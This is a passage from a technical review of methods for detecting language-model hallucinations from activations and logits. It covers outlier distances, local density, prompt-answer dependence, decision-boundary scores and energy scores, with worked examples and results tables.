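Vazhentsev and colleagues then used the bad answers. They computed the average token distance at every layer, reduced these numbers to ten, and fitted a linear regression to predict an answer's quality. Some versions also used the probability of the whole answer as an input.

The resulting regression is a kind of probe, not strictly an outlier score, because it can give a negative weight to the distance at some layer, so that a more typical activation there counts as a sign of error. Its success shows that the distances help predict answer quality, but not that bad answers lie farther from the bulk of activations.

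How informative the distances are depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the regression on relative distances alone had a PRR of 0.61, compared with 0.38 for answer probability. On TriviaQA, probability did better, with 0.69 compared with 0.39 for the distances. This is some evidence against the argument from sparse training data, which should apply most clearly to recall of obscure facts.

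Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the regression on datasets left out of its training, which used 400 examples from each of the others. The table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B with the version of the regression that combines relative distances with answer probability. For MedQUAD, the grade is AlignScore.

| Dataset | Answer probability alone | Regression trained on this dataset | Regression trained on other datasets |
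|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

When tested on unseen datasets, the regression did worse than answer probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. One likely reason is that a new subject or format moves all activations away from the old reference set, whether the answers are right or wrong. SciQ was an exception, and on MMLU the regression stayed well ahead of probability. A hybrid that ranks answers with low distance scores by probability alone was more robust. It had the best average rank on unseen datasets, but its PRR of 0.28 on TruthfulQA only matched answer probability.

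A separate test involved finding false claims within longer texts generated by Mistral 7B. A regression on relative distances had an AUROC of 0.65, slightly above the 0.62 for claim probability. Combining the regression with a stronger probability score raised that score's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75.

The trained methods added only 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added more than 300%. But Vazhentsev and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

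### When most answers are wrong

Agnimo and colleagues included the Mahalanobis family among their 46 measures of uncertainty, which they tested on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Each of their four tasks has its own definition of an error:

- In RAGTruth, the response contained at least one passage that the annotators had marked.
- In PreciseWikiQA, the model gave a wrong answer to a short question based on Wikipedia. Refusals did not count.
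- In LongWiki, a long answer scored below 0.5 on a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number.
- In NonExistentRefusal, the question was about something invented, and the model failed to reject the premise.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers in the last three tasks. The table shows the range of error rates across the three models and the average AUROC of each score.

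| Task | Errors | Mahalanobis | Relative | Robust | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57–67% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 86–93% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| LongWiki | 74–89% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83–96% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Mahalanobis and relative distance were each among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the robust version was among them in 7. Most of the averages were below 0.5, so hallucinations tended to look more typical than sound answers.

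Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinations need not be atypical, because they come from the same model as every other answer. The choice of reference set probably also matters. They fitted it to each task's training examples and do not describe filtering them for correctness. Since most answers were wrong, the reference sets probably consisted mainly of hallucinations, as in the first row of the artificial example. The study is therefore evidence that hallucinations are not outliers among a model's own outputs, but it does not test their distance from correct outputs alone.

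Questions about invented things show the effect most clearly. Llama 2 7B rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 cases, so sound answers were the unusual outputs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.18 for detecting its hallucinations, which means that when a sound answer was paired with a hallucination, the sound answer was farther from the centre 82% of the time. The pattern did not hold for Llama 2 13B, which accepted the false premise in 83% of cases but had an AUROC of 0.60.

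PreciseWikiQA is the task most like the invented biography, because the model must recall specific facts. Mahalanobis distance from the centre gave almost no information about whether these short factual answers were right, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 in all three models. About nine in ten answers were wrong, so if the right ones had formed a separate group, they should have been outliers and the AUROC should have been well below 0.5.

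On RAGTruth, response length may be part of the explanation. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. These distances use activations averaged over the whole response, and an average over many tokens tends to lie closer to the centre than an average over a few. Long responses could therefore both look more typical and contain more hallucinations because they are longer.

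An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative. Reversing the Mahalanobis score on RAGTruth would give an average of 0.73, higher than any of the 46 measures achieved. But one needs labelled examples to know whether to reverse the score, and on NonExistentRefusal reversing it would raise the AUROC for Llama 2 7B and lower it for Llama 2 13B.

All these distances may also be unreliable because each reference set came from only 1,000 training examples, while the three models use at least 4,096 numbers per activation. A thousand averaged activations have zero variance in more than 3,000 directions, where the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero. Software can avoid this, for instance by adding a small amount to every variance, but the distances then depend heavily on the amount added.

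One result suggests that Mahalanobis distance treated almost any new answer as an outlier, whether it was true or false. Agnimo and colleagues also tested a combined score, which averaged an answer's percentiles for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both relative to the training examples. On every task, its AUROC was almost identical to that of perplexity alone, even where distance alone gave a very different ranking. This would happen if nearly every test answer lay farther out than all the training answers, because those test answers would then have the same distance percentile.

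## Outliers among near neighbours and relative to the prompt

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single cloud, so it misses gaps inside the cloud. Gaps are likely if reliable answers form many clusters, such as one for dates and another for drug names. Clusters can also differ in density, so a distance that is ordinary in one may be extreme in another.

### The local outlier factor

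Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor (LOF) for such data in *LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers* (2000). For a chosen number of neighbours, k, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the point's k nearest reference points. The distance to the farthest of them is the point's k-distance.
2. For each neighbour, take the larger of two numbers: its distance from the point and its own k-distance. This is the reachability distance, which keeps tiny gaps between points from dominating the result.
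3. Average the reachability distances and divide 1 by the result. This is the point's local density.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the point's own local density. This ratio is the LOF.

A LOF near 1 is typical, and a much larger value marks a local outlier.

Suppose activations have one coordinate, and the reference set has a tight cluster at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a loose one at 10, 12, 14 and 16. The table shows the calculation for two new points with k = 2.

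| | New point at 1.3 | New point at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference points | 0.3 and 0.2 | 16 and 14 |
| Distances to them | 1.0 and 1.1 | 2 and 4 |
| Their k-distances | 0.2 and 0.1 | 4 and 2 |
| Reachability distances | 1.0 and 1.1 | 4 and 4 |
| Local density | 1/1.05 = 0.95 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Neighbours' local densities | 1/0.15 = 6.67 each | 1/3 = 0.33 each |
| LOF | 7.0 | 1.33 |

The neighbours' densities are calculated the same way. For example, the reachability distance from the point at 0.3 is 0.1 to the point at 0.2 and 0.2 to the point at 0.1, which average 0.15.

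The point at 18 is farther from the overall mean of 6.6 than the point at 1.3 is, and its nearest neighbour is also farther away, so Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance both rank it as more atypical. LOF ranks 1.3 far higher because its gap of 1 from the nearby cluster is large compared with the 0.1 spacing between the cluster's points. A new point at 5 would be even closer to the overall mean but would have an LOF of about 32.

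The LOF depends on the choice of k. Each point in the tight cluster has only three neighbours there, so with k = 4 its fourth neighbour is almost 10 away. The point that had an LOF of 1.3 then scores 1.0, which makes it look typical.

There is little direct evidence on whether hallucinations are local outliers. None of the studies below computes LOF on a language model's activations and compares the scores of right and wrong answers. They test related ideas, and the study whose method is closest to a plain nearest-neighbour score uses attention instead of activations.

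### Translations that lose their source

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) studied a German-to-English translation model with about 77 million parameters. Human annotators had marked 294 of the 3,415 translations used in the study as hallucinations, meaning that they had content detached from the source or erroneous repetition. Ordinary mistranslations did not count. In one hallucination, a sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

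As the model translates, it divides its attention among the source words. Averaging this attention over the whole translation gives each source word a share, and the shares add up to 1. The detector compares these shares with those from up to 1,000 good translations of similar length, chosen with an automatic quality score. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount of attention moved times the number of positions it moves. For example, turning (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0.5) means moving 0.5 by two positions, so the distance is 1. The detector's score is the average of the four smallest distances.

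A simpler detector measures how far the shares are from an even split among all source words, so it needs no reference translations. The table gives the AUROC of both detectors.

| Hallucinations | Number | Nearest good translations | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Repetitive | 86 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| All | 294 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

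Detached translation should be the best case for the outlier view, because a model rarely ignores its source in good translations, and its attention to the source should show when it does. The results largely support this, since the hallucinations stood out even though the other translations included 1,073 ordinary errors. Filtering the reference set for quality made little difference, as the AUROC was still 0.83 with translations of any quality. Hallucinations were therefore unusual among all the model's translations, not just compared with its good ones. For the chat models in the previous section, by contrast, removing bad answers from the reference set made a large difference.

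Distance from an even split of attention detected the most extreme cases, fully detached translations, better than distance from neighbours did, because attention in these translations tends to concentrate on a few source tokens, such as punctuation. Neighbours helped most with repetitive output, partly because of its length. When Guerreiro and colleagues compared translations with references of any length, the overall AUROC fell to 0.81. The detector also missed exact copies of the German sentence, because attention moves through the source word by word in a copy, much as it does in a good translation. At a threshold that caught 90% of hallucinations, the detector also flagged 48% of the other translations.

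An invented biography is a harder case. The model has no source text to ignore, and if it makes up a doctorate for Martin Monperrus, it may attend to his name just as it would when recalling his real doctorate.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, did use activations. Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a point. If neighbours lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles their number; if they fill a plane, it quadruples it. The basic estimate is:

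dimension = 1 / average of ln(distance to farthest neighbour / distance to nearer neighbour)

The average excludes the farthest neighbour. For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.3, and for distances 11, 12, 13 and 14 it is 6.4. Multiplying the first set of distances by ten leaves the estimate at 1.3, so sparsity alone doesn't raise it. A high value can mean that a point is isolated from a compact group, or that its surroundings spread in many directions.

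Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have higher dimensions because such answers mix the human text of the prompt with a continuation that departs from it. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B on 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, and counted an answer as wrong if its wording overlapped too little with the reference answer. For each answer, they took the activation at the last token in a middle layer and estimated the dimension from that activation's 500 nearest neighbours, using a refined version of the formula.

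The average AUROC was 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.76 for the larger. Semantic entropy, the sampling method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, scored 0.69 and 0.74. A probe trained on 3,000 labelled examples per dataset scored only about 0.62 for both models.

These results are among the better evidence for the outlier view, because the method needs no labels and doesn't depend on wrong answers being rare. Llama 2 7B answered only 26% of HotpotQA questions correctly, yet the method's AUROC there was 0.71. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance was often larger for correct answers than for wrong ones when most answers were wrong.

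The effect may not be local. Detection improved as the number of neighbours grew and was best when they included nearly the whole dataset. Taking the neighbours from a different dataset made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.77. Wrong answers seem to differ from right ones in how their distances to other answers are distributed, but this does not necessarily mean that they lie in unusually sparse regions.

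### Scores within clusters

Another approach is to find clusters first, then score each activation against the nearest one. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. In some of their models, 4,096 numbers become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active. They group harmless examples into clusters and measure how far a new example is from the nearest cluster centre, counting only features that are often active. A second version fits a small correction to the autoencoder for each cluster and measures how badly the corrected autoencoder reconstructs the new activation.

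Clustering can help because examples in the same cluster share many active features. For Llama 3 8B, 22 directions captured 90% of the variation in a typical cluster's most frequent features. Distances are therefore more meaningful than they would be if the data varied freely in thousands of directions.

The main tests covered requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks, but not hallucination. On five models of 8 to 26 billion parameters, the two versions had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. Replacing one centre with many therefore improved the average only slightly, although on gpt-oss-20b it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.90 and 0.92.

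Chen and colleagues then added harmless text of kinds absent from the reference set. The first version's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, and was below chance in three of them. It recovered to at least 0.96 after they adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The outlier score had flagged unfamiliar text as unsafe, and separating the two required labels. A hallucination detector could similarly flag true answers about unfamiliar subjects as hallucinations.

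Clusters also suggest why a local score might catch only some hallucinations. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes three types:

- Center-drift: the context is weak, and the model drifts towards common, generic words.
- Wrong-well convergence: the model settles in a coherent cluster that doesn't fit the context, which produces detailed and convincing falsehoods.
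- Coverage gap: the prompt calls for a combination of ideas absent from training, and no cluster fits.

Only a coverage gap is a local outlier in this scheme. A wrong-well hallucination lies deep inside a cluster, where LOF would score it as normal, and the invented doctorate may well be of this type. Korun found clusters in the token embeddings of 11 small models and suggested using nearest-neighbour distances to find coverage gaps, but did not test these distances as a detector.

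A follow-up, Korun's *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 15 vague prompts such as "It is", 15 ambiguous ones such as "The bank announced record levels of", and 15 strings of improbable technical terms. The generated tokens did not fall into the zones predicted for each type of prompt. In the last layer, 7% of tokens generated from vague prompts fell in the center-drift zone, compared with 9% of those from technical prompts. Activations after technical prompts were closest to the origin on average in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from either other group was statistically significant in at most 4 runs.

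*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) rescaled the activations so that they varied equally along every main direction, and doubled the number of prompts. Alignment with the nearest cluster was now highest for ambiguous prompts (0.180), followed by vague (0.172) and technical ones (0.168), as the taxonomy predicts. But the difference between ambiguous and technical prompts was significant in only 8 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests. Another measure separated vague from technical prompts in 13 of 20 runs with the original prompts, but in only 1 with the larger set.

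These experiments compare kinds of prompt rather than true and false output. A continuation of "It is" does not have to contain anything false, and "The bank announced record levels of" has sensible endings about both money and water.

### The prompt as the reference set

A reference set can also change with every question. If the prompt's activations serve as the reference, an answer is an outlier when its activations are unlike those of the prompt. This suits tasks where the answer should follow a document in the prompt.

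Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within prompt + average similarity within answer − 2 × average similarity between prompt and answer

If the average within the prompt is 0.6, the average within the answer is 0.7, and the average between the prompt and the answer is 0.5, then MMD² is 0.3. If the average between them is 0.65 instead, MMD² is 0. To make texts of different lengths comparable, the detector converts each distance into a score based on how often a distance that large would arise by chance.

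The detector reads the outputs of at most six attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Oblovatny and colleagues chose the heads that best separated hallucinated from sound answers in labelled examples, so the method is not a pure outlier score. The labels came from GPT-4o for SQuAD and CoQA, two sets of questions about passages, and from humans for RAGTruth. The table gives the AUROC.

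| Test set | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CoQA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The method did very well on SQuAD but performed close to chance on RAGTruth summaries, although summarization should be a natural use for it. RAGTruth has longer documents and responses, and a single wrong detail in a long summary may barely change the average similarity.

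The choice of heads can reverse the result. Oblovatny and colleagues also selected heads without any examples of hallucination, using pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first. With heads selected on SNLI, a collection of such pairs, the AUROCs on SQuAD were 0.86, 0.54 and 0.94 for the three models in the table. With heads selected on MNLI, another collection, they were 0.41, 0.40 and 0.43. Hallucinated answers tended to be farther from the prompt in some heads and closer to it in others, which is hard to reconcile with a general shift away from the prompt.

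Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, measure the statistical dependence between prompt and answer representations instead of the distance between them. Their detector, HIDE, selects up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer, and takes their activations from the middle layer. It then computes a modified form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is meant to be high when patterns of similarity among the prompt tokens match those among the answer tokens. HIDE treats a low score as a sign of hallucination.

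HIDE was tested on six open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with four question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if another model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9. HIDE's average AUROC for each model was between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.44 to 0.57 for perplexity.

However, the score may mostly measure the length of the answer. HIDE computes the similarity of two activations as e raised to the power of −γ times their squared distance, where γ is a setting. If γ is very small, every similarity is close to 1, and the formula for the score reduces to:

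score ≈ (n − 1) / n²

Here n is the number of tokens taken from each side, and a short answer limits it. The score is then 0 for n = 1, 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.05 for n = 20, whatever the tokens are.

Two published results suggest that this happened, at least for Llama 3 8B. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.25, as the reduced formula predicts, and the standard form of the criterion, which is exactly zero when all similarities are equal, never exceeded 0.00000000003. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a threshold of about 0.12. Under the reduced formula, that threshold accepts answers with two to seven key tokens and flags all others.

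Answer length could predict the labels quite well, because the reference answers are short and a long answer rarely resembles one closely enough to count as correct. Length would also explain the main failure that Chatterjee and colleagues report. Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Greece", a single token, when asked which country *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* is set in, and HIDE scored this answer zero. On TriviaQA, where such answers are common, the AUROC for the four Llama models was only 0.58 to 0.66. HIDE's results are therefore weak evidence that hallucinated answers lose their connection to the prompt.

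## Closeness to a decision boundary

The detectors in the last two sections compare an answer's activations with other activations. Another group compares the answer's activations with the weights of the output layer, which determine the decision boundaries between tokens, so these detectors need no reference set.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to detect hallucinations with OOD detectors. They adapted two detectors built for image classifiers, NCI and fDBD. Liu and Qin introduced NCI in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) and fDBD in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023).

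### Two scores from the output layer

fDBD starts with the distance from an activation to a boundary. Suppose token A has the highest logit and B is a rival. The boundary between them is the flat surface where their logits are equal, so the usual formula for the distance from a point to a plane applies:

distance to B's boundary = (logit of A − logit of B) / length of (weights of A − weights of B)

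This can underestimate the distance, because a third token may have a higher logit than both A and B at the point where they tie, but it is exact for the nearest boundary. fDBD averages the distance over the alternatives to A, then divides by the activation's distance from the centre of the training activations. Liu and Qin added this division because activations far from the centre tend to be farther from the boundaries too, whether or not the picture is familiar. Comparing pictures at equal distances from the centre separated familiar from unfamiliar ones better.

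NCI stands for "neural collapse inspired". If training continues after a classifier gets all its training pictures right, the activations for each class contract towards a single point. Seen from the centre, that point lies in the direction of the class's output weights. NCI measures how well a new activation lines up with the weights of the top token:

NCI = length of A's weights × cosine of the angle between A's weights and (activation − centre)

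If the output layer has no biases and the centre is the origin, this equals the top logit divided by the length of the activation.

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and no biases, and the centre is at the origin. The activation (2, 1) has logits of 2, 1 and −2 and a length of √5 ≈ 2.236, so its NCI is 2/2.236 = 0.894. It lies (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.707 from the boundary between A and B, and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 from the boundary between A and C. These distances average 1.354, so its fDBD is 1.354/2.236 = 0.605. The table adds two more activations.

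| Activation | NCI | fDBD | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.894 | 0.605 | 0.72 |
| (1.2, 1) | 0.768 | 0.429 | 0.52 |
| (20, 10) | 0.894 | 0.605 | 0.99995 |

A low score suggests an error, so both detectors rank (1.2, 1) as the most likely error. Both give (20, 10) the same score as (2, 1), although it is ten times as far from the centre and its squared Mahalanobis distance would be a hundred times as large. This is because the centre is at the origin and there are no biases, so both scores depend only on an activation's direction.

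The image version of NCI included a term that made it more likely to flag inputs with short activations as unfamiliar, because unfamiliar images tended to lie closer to the origin than familiar ones. The language-model version drops this term. Even the original therefore does not support the idea that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the origin.

### Results on language models

Liu and colleagues computed each score at every token and averaged it over the answer. Their main tests used CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and any wrong final answer counted as a hallucination. The table gives the AUROC for two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The second row shows the best result on each task among ten existing methods, including perplexity, semantic entropy and asking the model whether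 its answer is true.

| Method | Llama, Commonsense | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, Commonsense | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Best of ten existing methods | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD, all rivals | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
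| fDBD, chosen number of rivals | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The gains over perplexity are consistent, but the gains over the best existing method are at most 4.5 percentage points. AQuA has only 254 questions, so small differences there could be due to chance. The last row also depends on labelled questions, which Liu and colleagues used to choose the number of rivals.

On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD had an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K, compared with 0.77 for perplexity and 0.76 for NCI. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.58 for perplexity. Both detectors add less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that Llama needs per token.

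NCI and fDBD also did well outside reasoning tasks. On TruthfulQA, where another model judged the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, NCI had an AUROC of 0.682 and fDBD 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Averaging over a chain of reasoning can pick up many points near a decision boundary, but a short answer has few. Like Vazhentsev and colleagues' token distances, the method is weakest on factual recall, where the outlier view should apply most clearly.

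### Undecided or atypical?

These results may arise because hallucinations resemble the unfamiliar pictures the detectors were built to catch, or because models make more mistakes when two tokens are nearly tied, as researchers have long assumed.

On four sets of images unlike *CIFAR-10*, fDBD had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the top class's probability and 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance. Closeness to a boundary is therefore a known sign of unfamiliar input, and hallucinated answers are also close to a boundary, which supports the view that they are atypical. The scores also outperform perplexity, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens were, so they seem to contain information that probability does not. If the activations behind reliable answers cluster around the directions of the token weights, an activation that points away from all of them is atypical in its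 direction, whatever its length.

However, the cluster argument needs a comparison with reliable activations, and the closest available test doesn't support it. NCI did worse when centred on the average activation for CommonsenseQA training questions (0.628) than when centred on the origin (0.661), and slightly worse than perplexity (0.632). That average may be a poor estimate of the centre of all training data, but without it NCI has no measured standard for what is typical.

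The number of rivals also matters less than one would expect from the atypicality account. With Llama on CommonsenseQA, fDBD had an AUROC of 0.686 using only the strongest rival, 0.692 using a thousand rivals and 0.682 using the whole vocabulary. With one rival, the score is the gap between the two highest logits, rescaled. The activation's position relative to more than 100,000 other boundaries therefore added almost no useful information beyond how close the top two tokens were.

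Beating perplexity doesn't show that a method detects anything unusual either, because perplexity is only one measure of indecision. In the toy example, (2, 1) and (20, 10) have very different probabilities but the same direction. If the length of an activation varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, removing the length could give a better measure of indecision without detecting anything unusual. On CommonsenseQA, a maximum softmax probability baseline matched NCI for Llama, at 0.660. The same baseline was useless for Qwen, at 0.499, so the choice of uncertainty measure can matter a lot.

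In image classification, closeness to a decision boundary is easily confused with being out-of-distribution (OOD). Li, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores show whether an input is ambiguous between known labels, which is different from whether it comes from a new distribution. Researchers have usually treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting OOD inputs as separate tasks, but *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this approach incomplete.

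In practice, OOD detectors tend to respond to misclassified inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared unfamiliar pictures with *CIFAR-10* pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly. Every OOD detector tested was much better at telling the unfamiliar pictures from the correctly classified ones than from the misclassified ones. This shows that an OOD detector can catch errors on data from the training distribution, though it could also mean that the misclassified pictures are themselves unusual.

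A better test would match right and wrong answers by the gap between their top two logits, then check whether an outlier score with a stated reference set still distinguishes them. Until someone shows that it does, closeness to a decision boundary is the simpler explanation. It explains the success of a single rival without assuming where reliable activations lie. It also fits an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that noise added to the middle layers disturbs hallucinated answers more than correct ones, since a small perturbation is more likely to change the outcome near a boundary.

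### Indecision comes in bursts

Entropy is another measure of indecision. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tracks entropy through an answer by Qwen3.5-9B. It is near zero at most tokens but jumps at a few, including an early one where the answer settles on Britain and a later one where it settles on the name "Nicola". The earlier text almost determines the words in between. Averaging over the whole answer, as NCI and fDBD do, can dilute the signal from the few tokens that determine whether the answer is right.

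*EDIS* (2026) counted entropy jumps in solutions to reasoning problems, defining a jump as a change of more than 0.7 from one token to the next. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49 jumps in correct solutions and 82 in incorrect ones. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 37 and 134. These counts aren't adjusted for length, so part of the difference could arise because incorrect solutions are longer. Still, they link error to indecision, whether or not the activations are unusual.

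Indecision doesn't have to come from missing knowledge either. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* uses the term "commitment failure" for cases where a model gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. It finds that these cases become steadily more common as models grow, in both the Qwen and Llama families. They fit poorly with the premise that hallucinations occur where training data is sparse. Errors made with high certainty are a problem for any score based on closeness to a decision boundary.

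### Prompts with unusual disagreement

A detector can also combine indecision and atypicality. The multiple-testing detector of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, described earlier, checks whether the sampled answers to a prompt disagree more than is usual for prompts the model answers correctly. It is strictly an outlier test, but it tests a prompt's four disagreement scores rather than its activations.

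The detector sorts the scores' p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising thresholds. For four scores and a target of 10% false alarms, leaving out a small safety factor, the thresholds are:

threshold for the j-th smallest p-value = 0.10 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) × j/4

This gives thresholds of 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The detector flags a prompt if any p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.02, 0.022, 0.3 and 0.5, the first is above its threshold of 0.012, but the second is below its threshold of 0.024, so the detector flags the prompt. It does not flag a prompt with p-values of 0.02, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so two moderately unusual scores can trigger a flag when one would not.

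Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the detector on four open-weight models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, with thresholds tuned to produce 10% false alarms. On TriviaQA, it caught 82% to 91% of hallucination-prone prompts, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97. On CoQA, it caught 57% to 71%, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91. It never beat the best single score by more than 1.5 percentage points of AUROC. Its main advantage is consistency. Lexical similarity, which measures overlap in wording between answers, was the best single score for two models on CoQA but caught only 30% to 57% of hallucination-prone prompts on TriviaQA.

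The labelling rule makes these results look better than they would in ordinary use. A prompt counts as sound only if at least 18 of its 20 answers are acceptable, so one with 17 acceptable answers and three wrong ones is labelled prone to hallucination. The label therefore partly reflects disagreement among the answers, which is also what the scores used to predict it measure. The rule is sensible for finding unreliable prompts, but the AUROCs are not comparable with those of detectors that classify single answers.

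### Spilled energy

Another family of scores treats logits as energies. In an energy-based model, every text has an energy, and a lower energy means a more probable text. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model offers two ways to compute the same energy. Suppose it has just written "The capital of Italy is Rome". One estimate comes from the logit of "Rome" when the model chose it. The other comes from the next step, by combining the logits of all tokens that could follow. The spilled energy is the difference:

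spilled energy = logit of the chosen token − ln(sum of e^logit over all tokens at the next step)

If the logit of "Rome" is 5 and the next step's logits are 5, 3 and 1, the second term is 5.14 and the spilled energy is −0.14. In theory it should be zero, and Minut and colleagues interpret a large difference as a sign of internal inconsistency and probable hallucination. (Their formulas disagree about its sign.)

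However, ordinary training does not make the two estimates agree. Adding 10 to every logit at the next step leaves that step's probabilities unchanged but shifts the spilled energy by 10. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which builds a related detector, acknowledges that logits are not strictly energies, because the training loss does not fix their scale. They behave like energies only as a side effect of how the network is initialized and how training restrains its weights. A large spill can therefore be a useful warning even though it is not in itself a contradiction.

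Minut and colleagues tested the score on nine datasets, using only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome". The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of two open-weight models.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Math | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
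| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average of all nine | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The score did very well on factual recall, where NCI and fDBD lose their advantage, but it was close to chance on Winogrande. For Llama, probes averaged 0.86 on the datasets they were trained on and about 0.61 on the others. Spilled energy, which needs no training, fell between these two averages.

Minut and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on sums of 13-digit numbers, giving the models both correct answers and answers that were off by a random amount. Spilled energy separated the two better than the plain logit did, even when the error was 10 or less. But these errors were supplied to the models, so the result may not hold for mistakes the models make themselves.

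A simpler score, marginal energy, uses only the combined logits from one step. The same value can indicate an error on one task and a correct answer on another. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3, for example, the same rule had an AUROC of 0.98 on one version of HotpotQA and 0.14 on IMDB. Without labels, a user would not know how to interpret the score.

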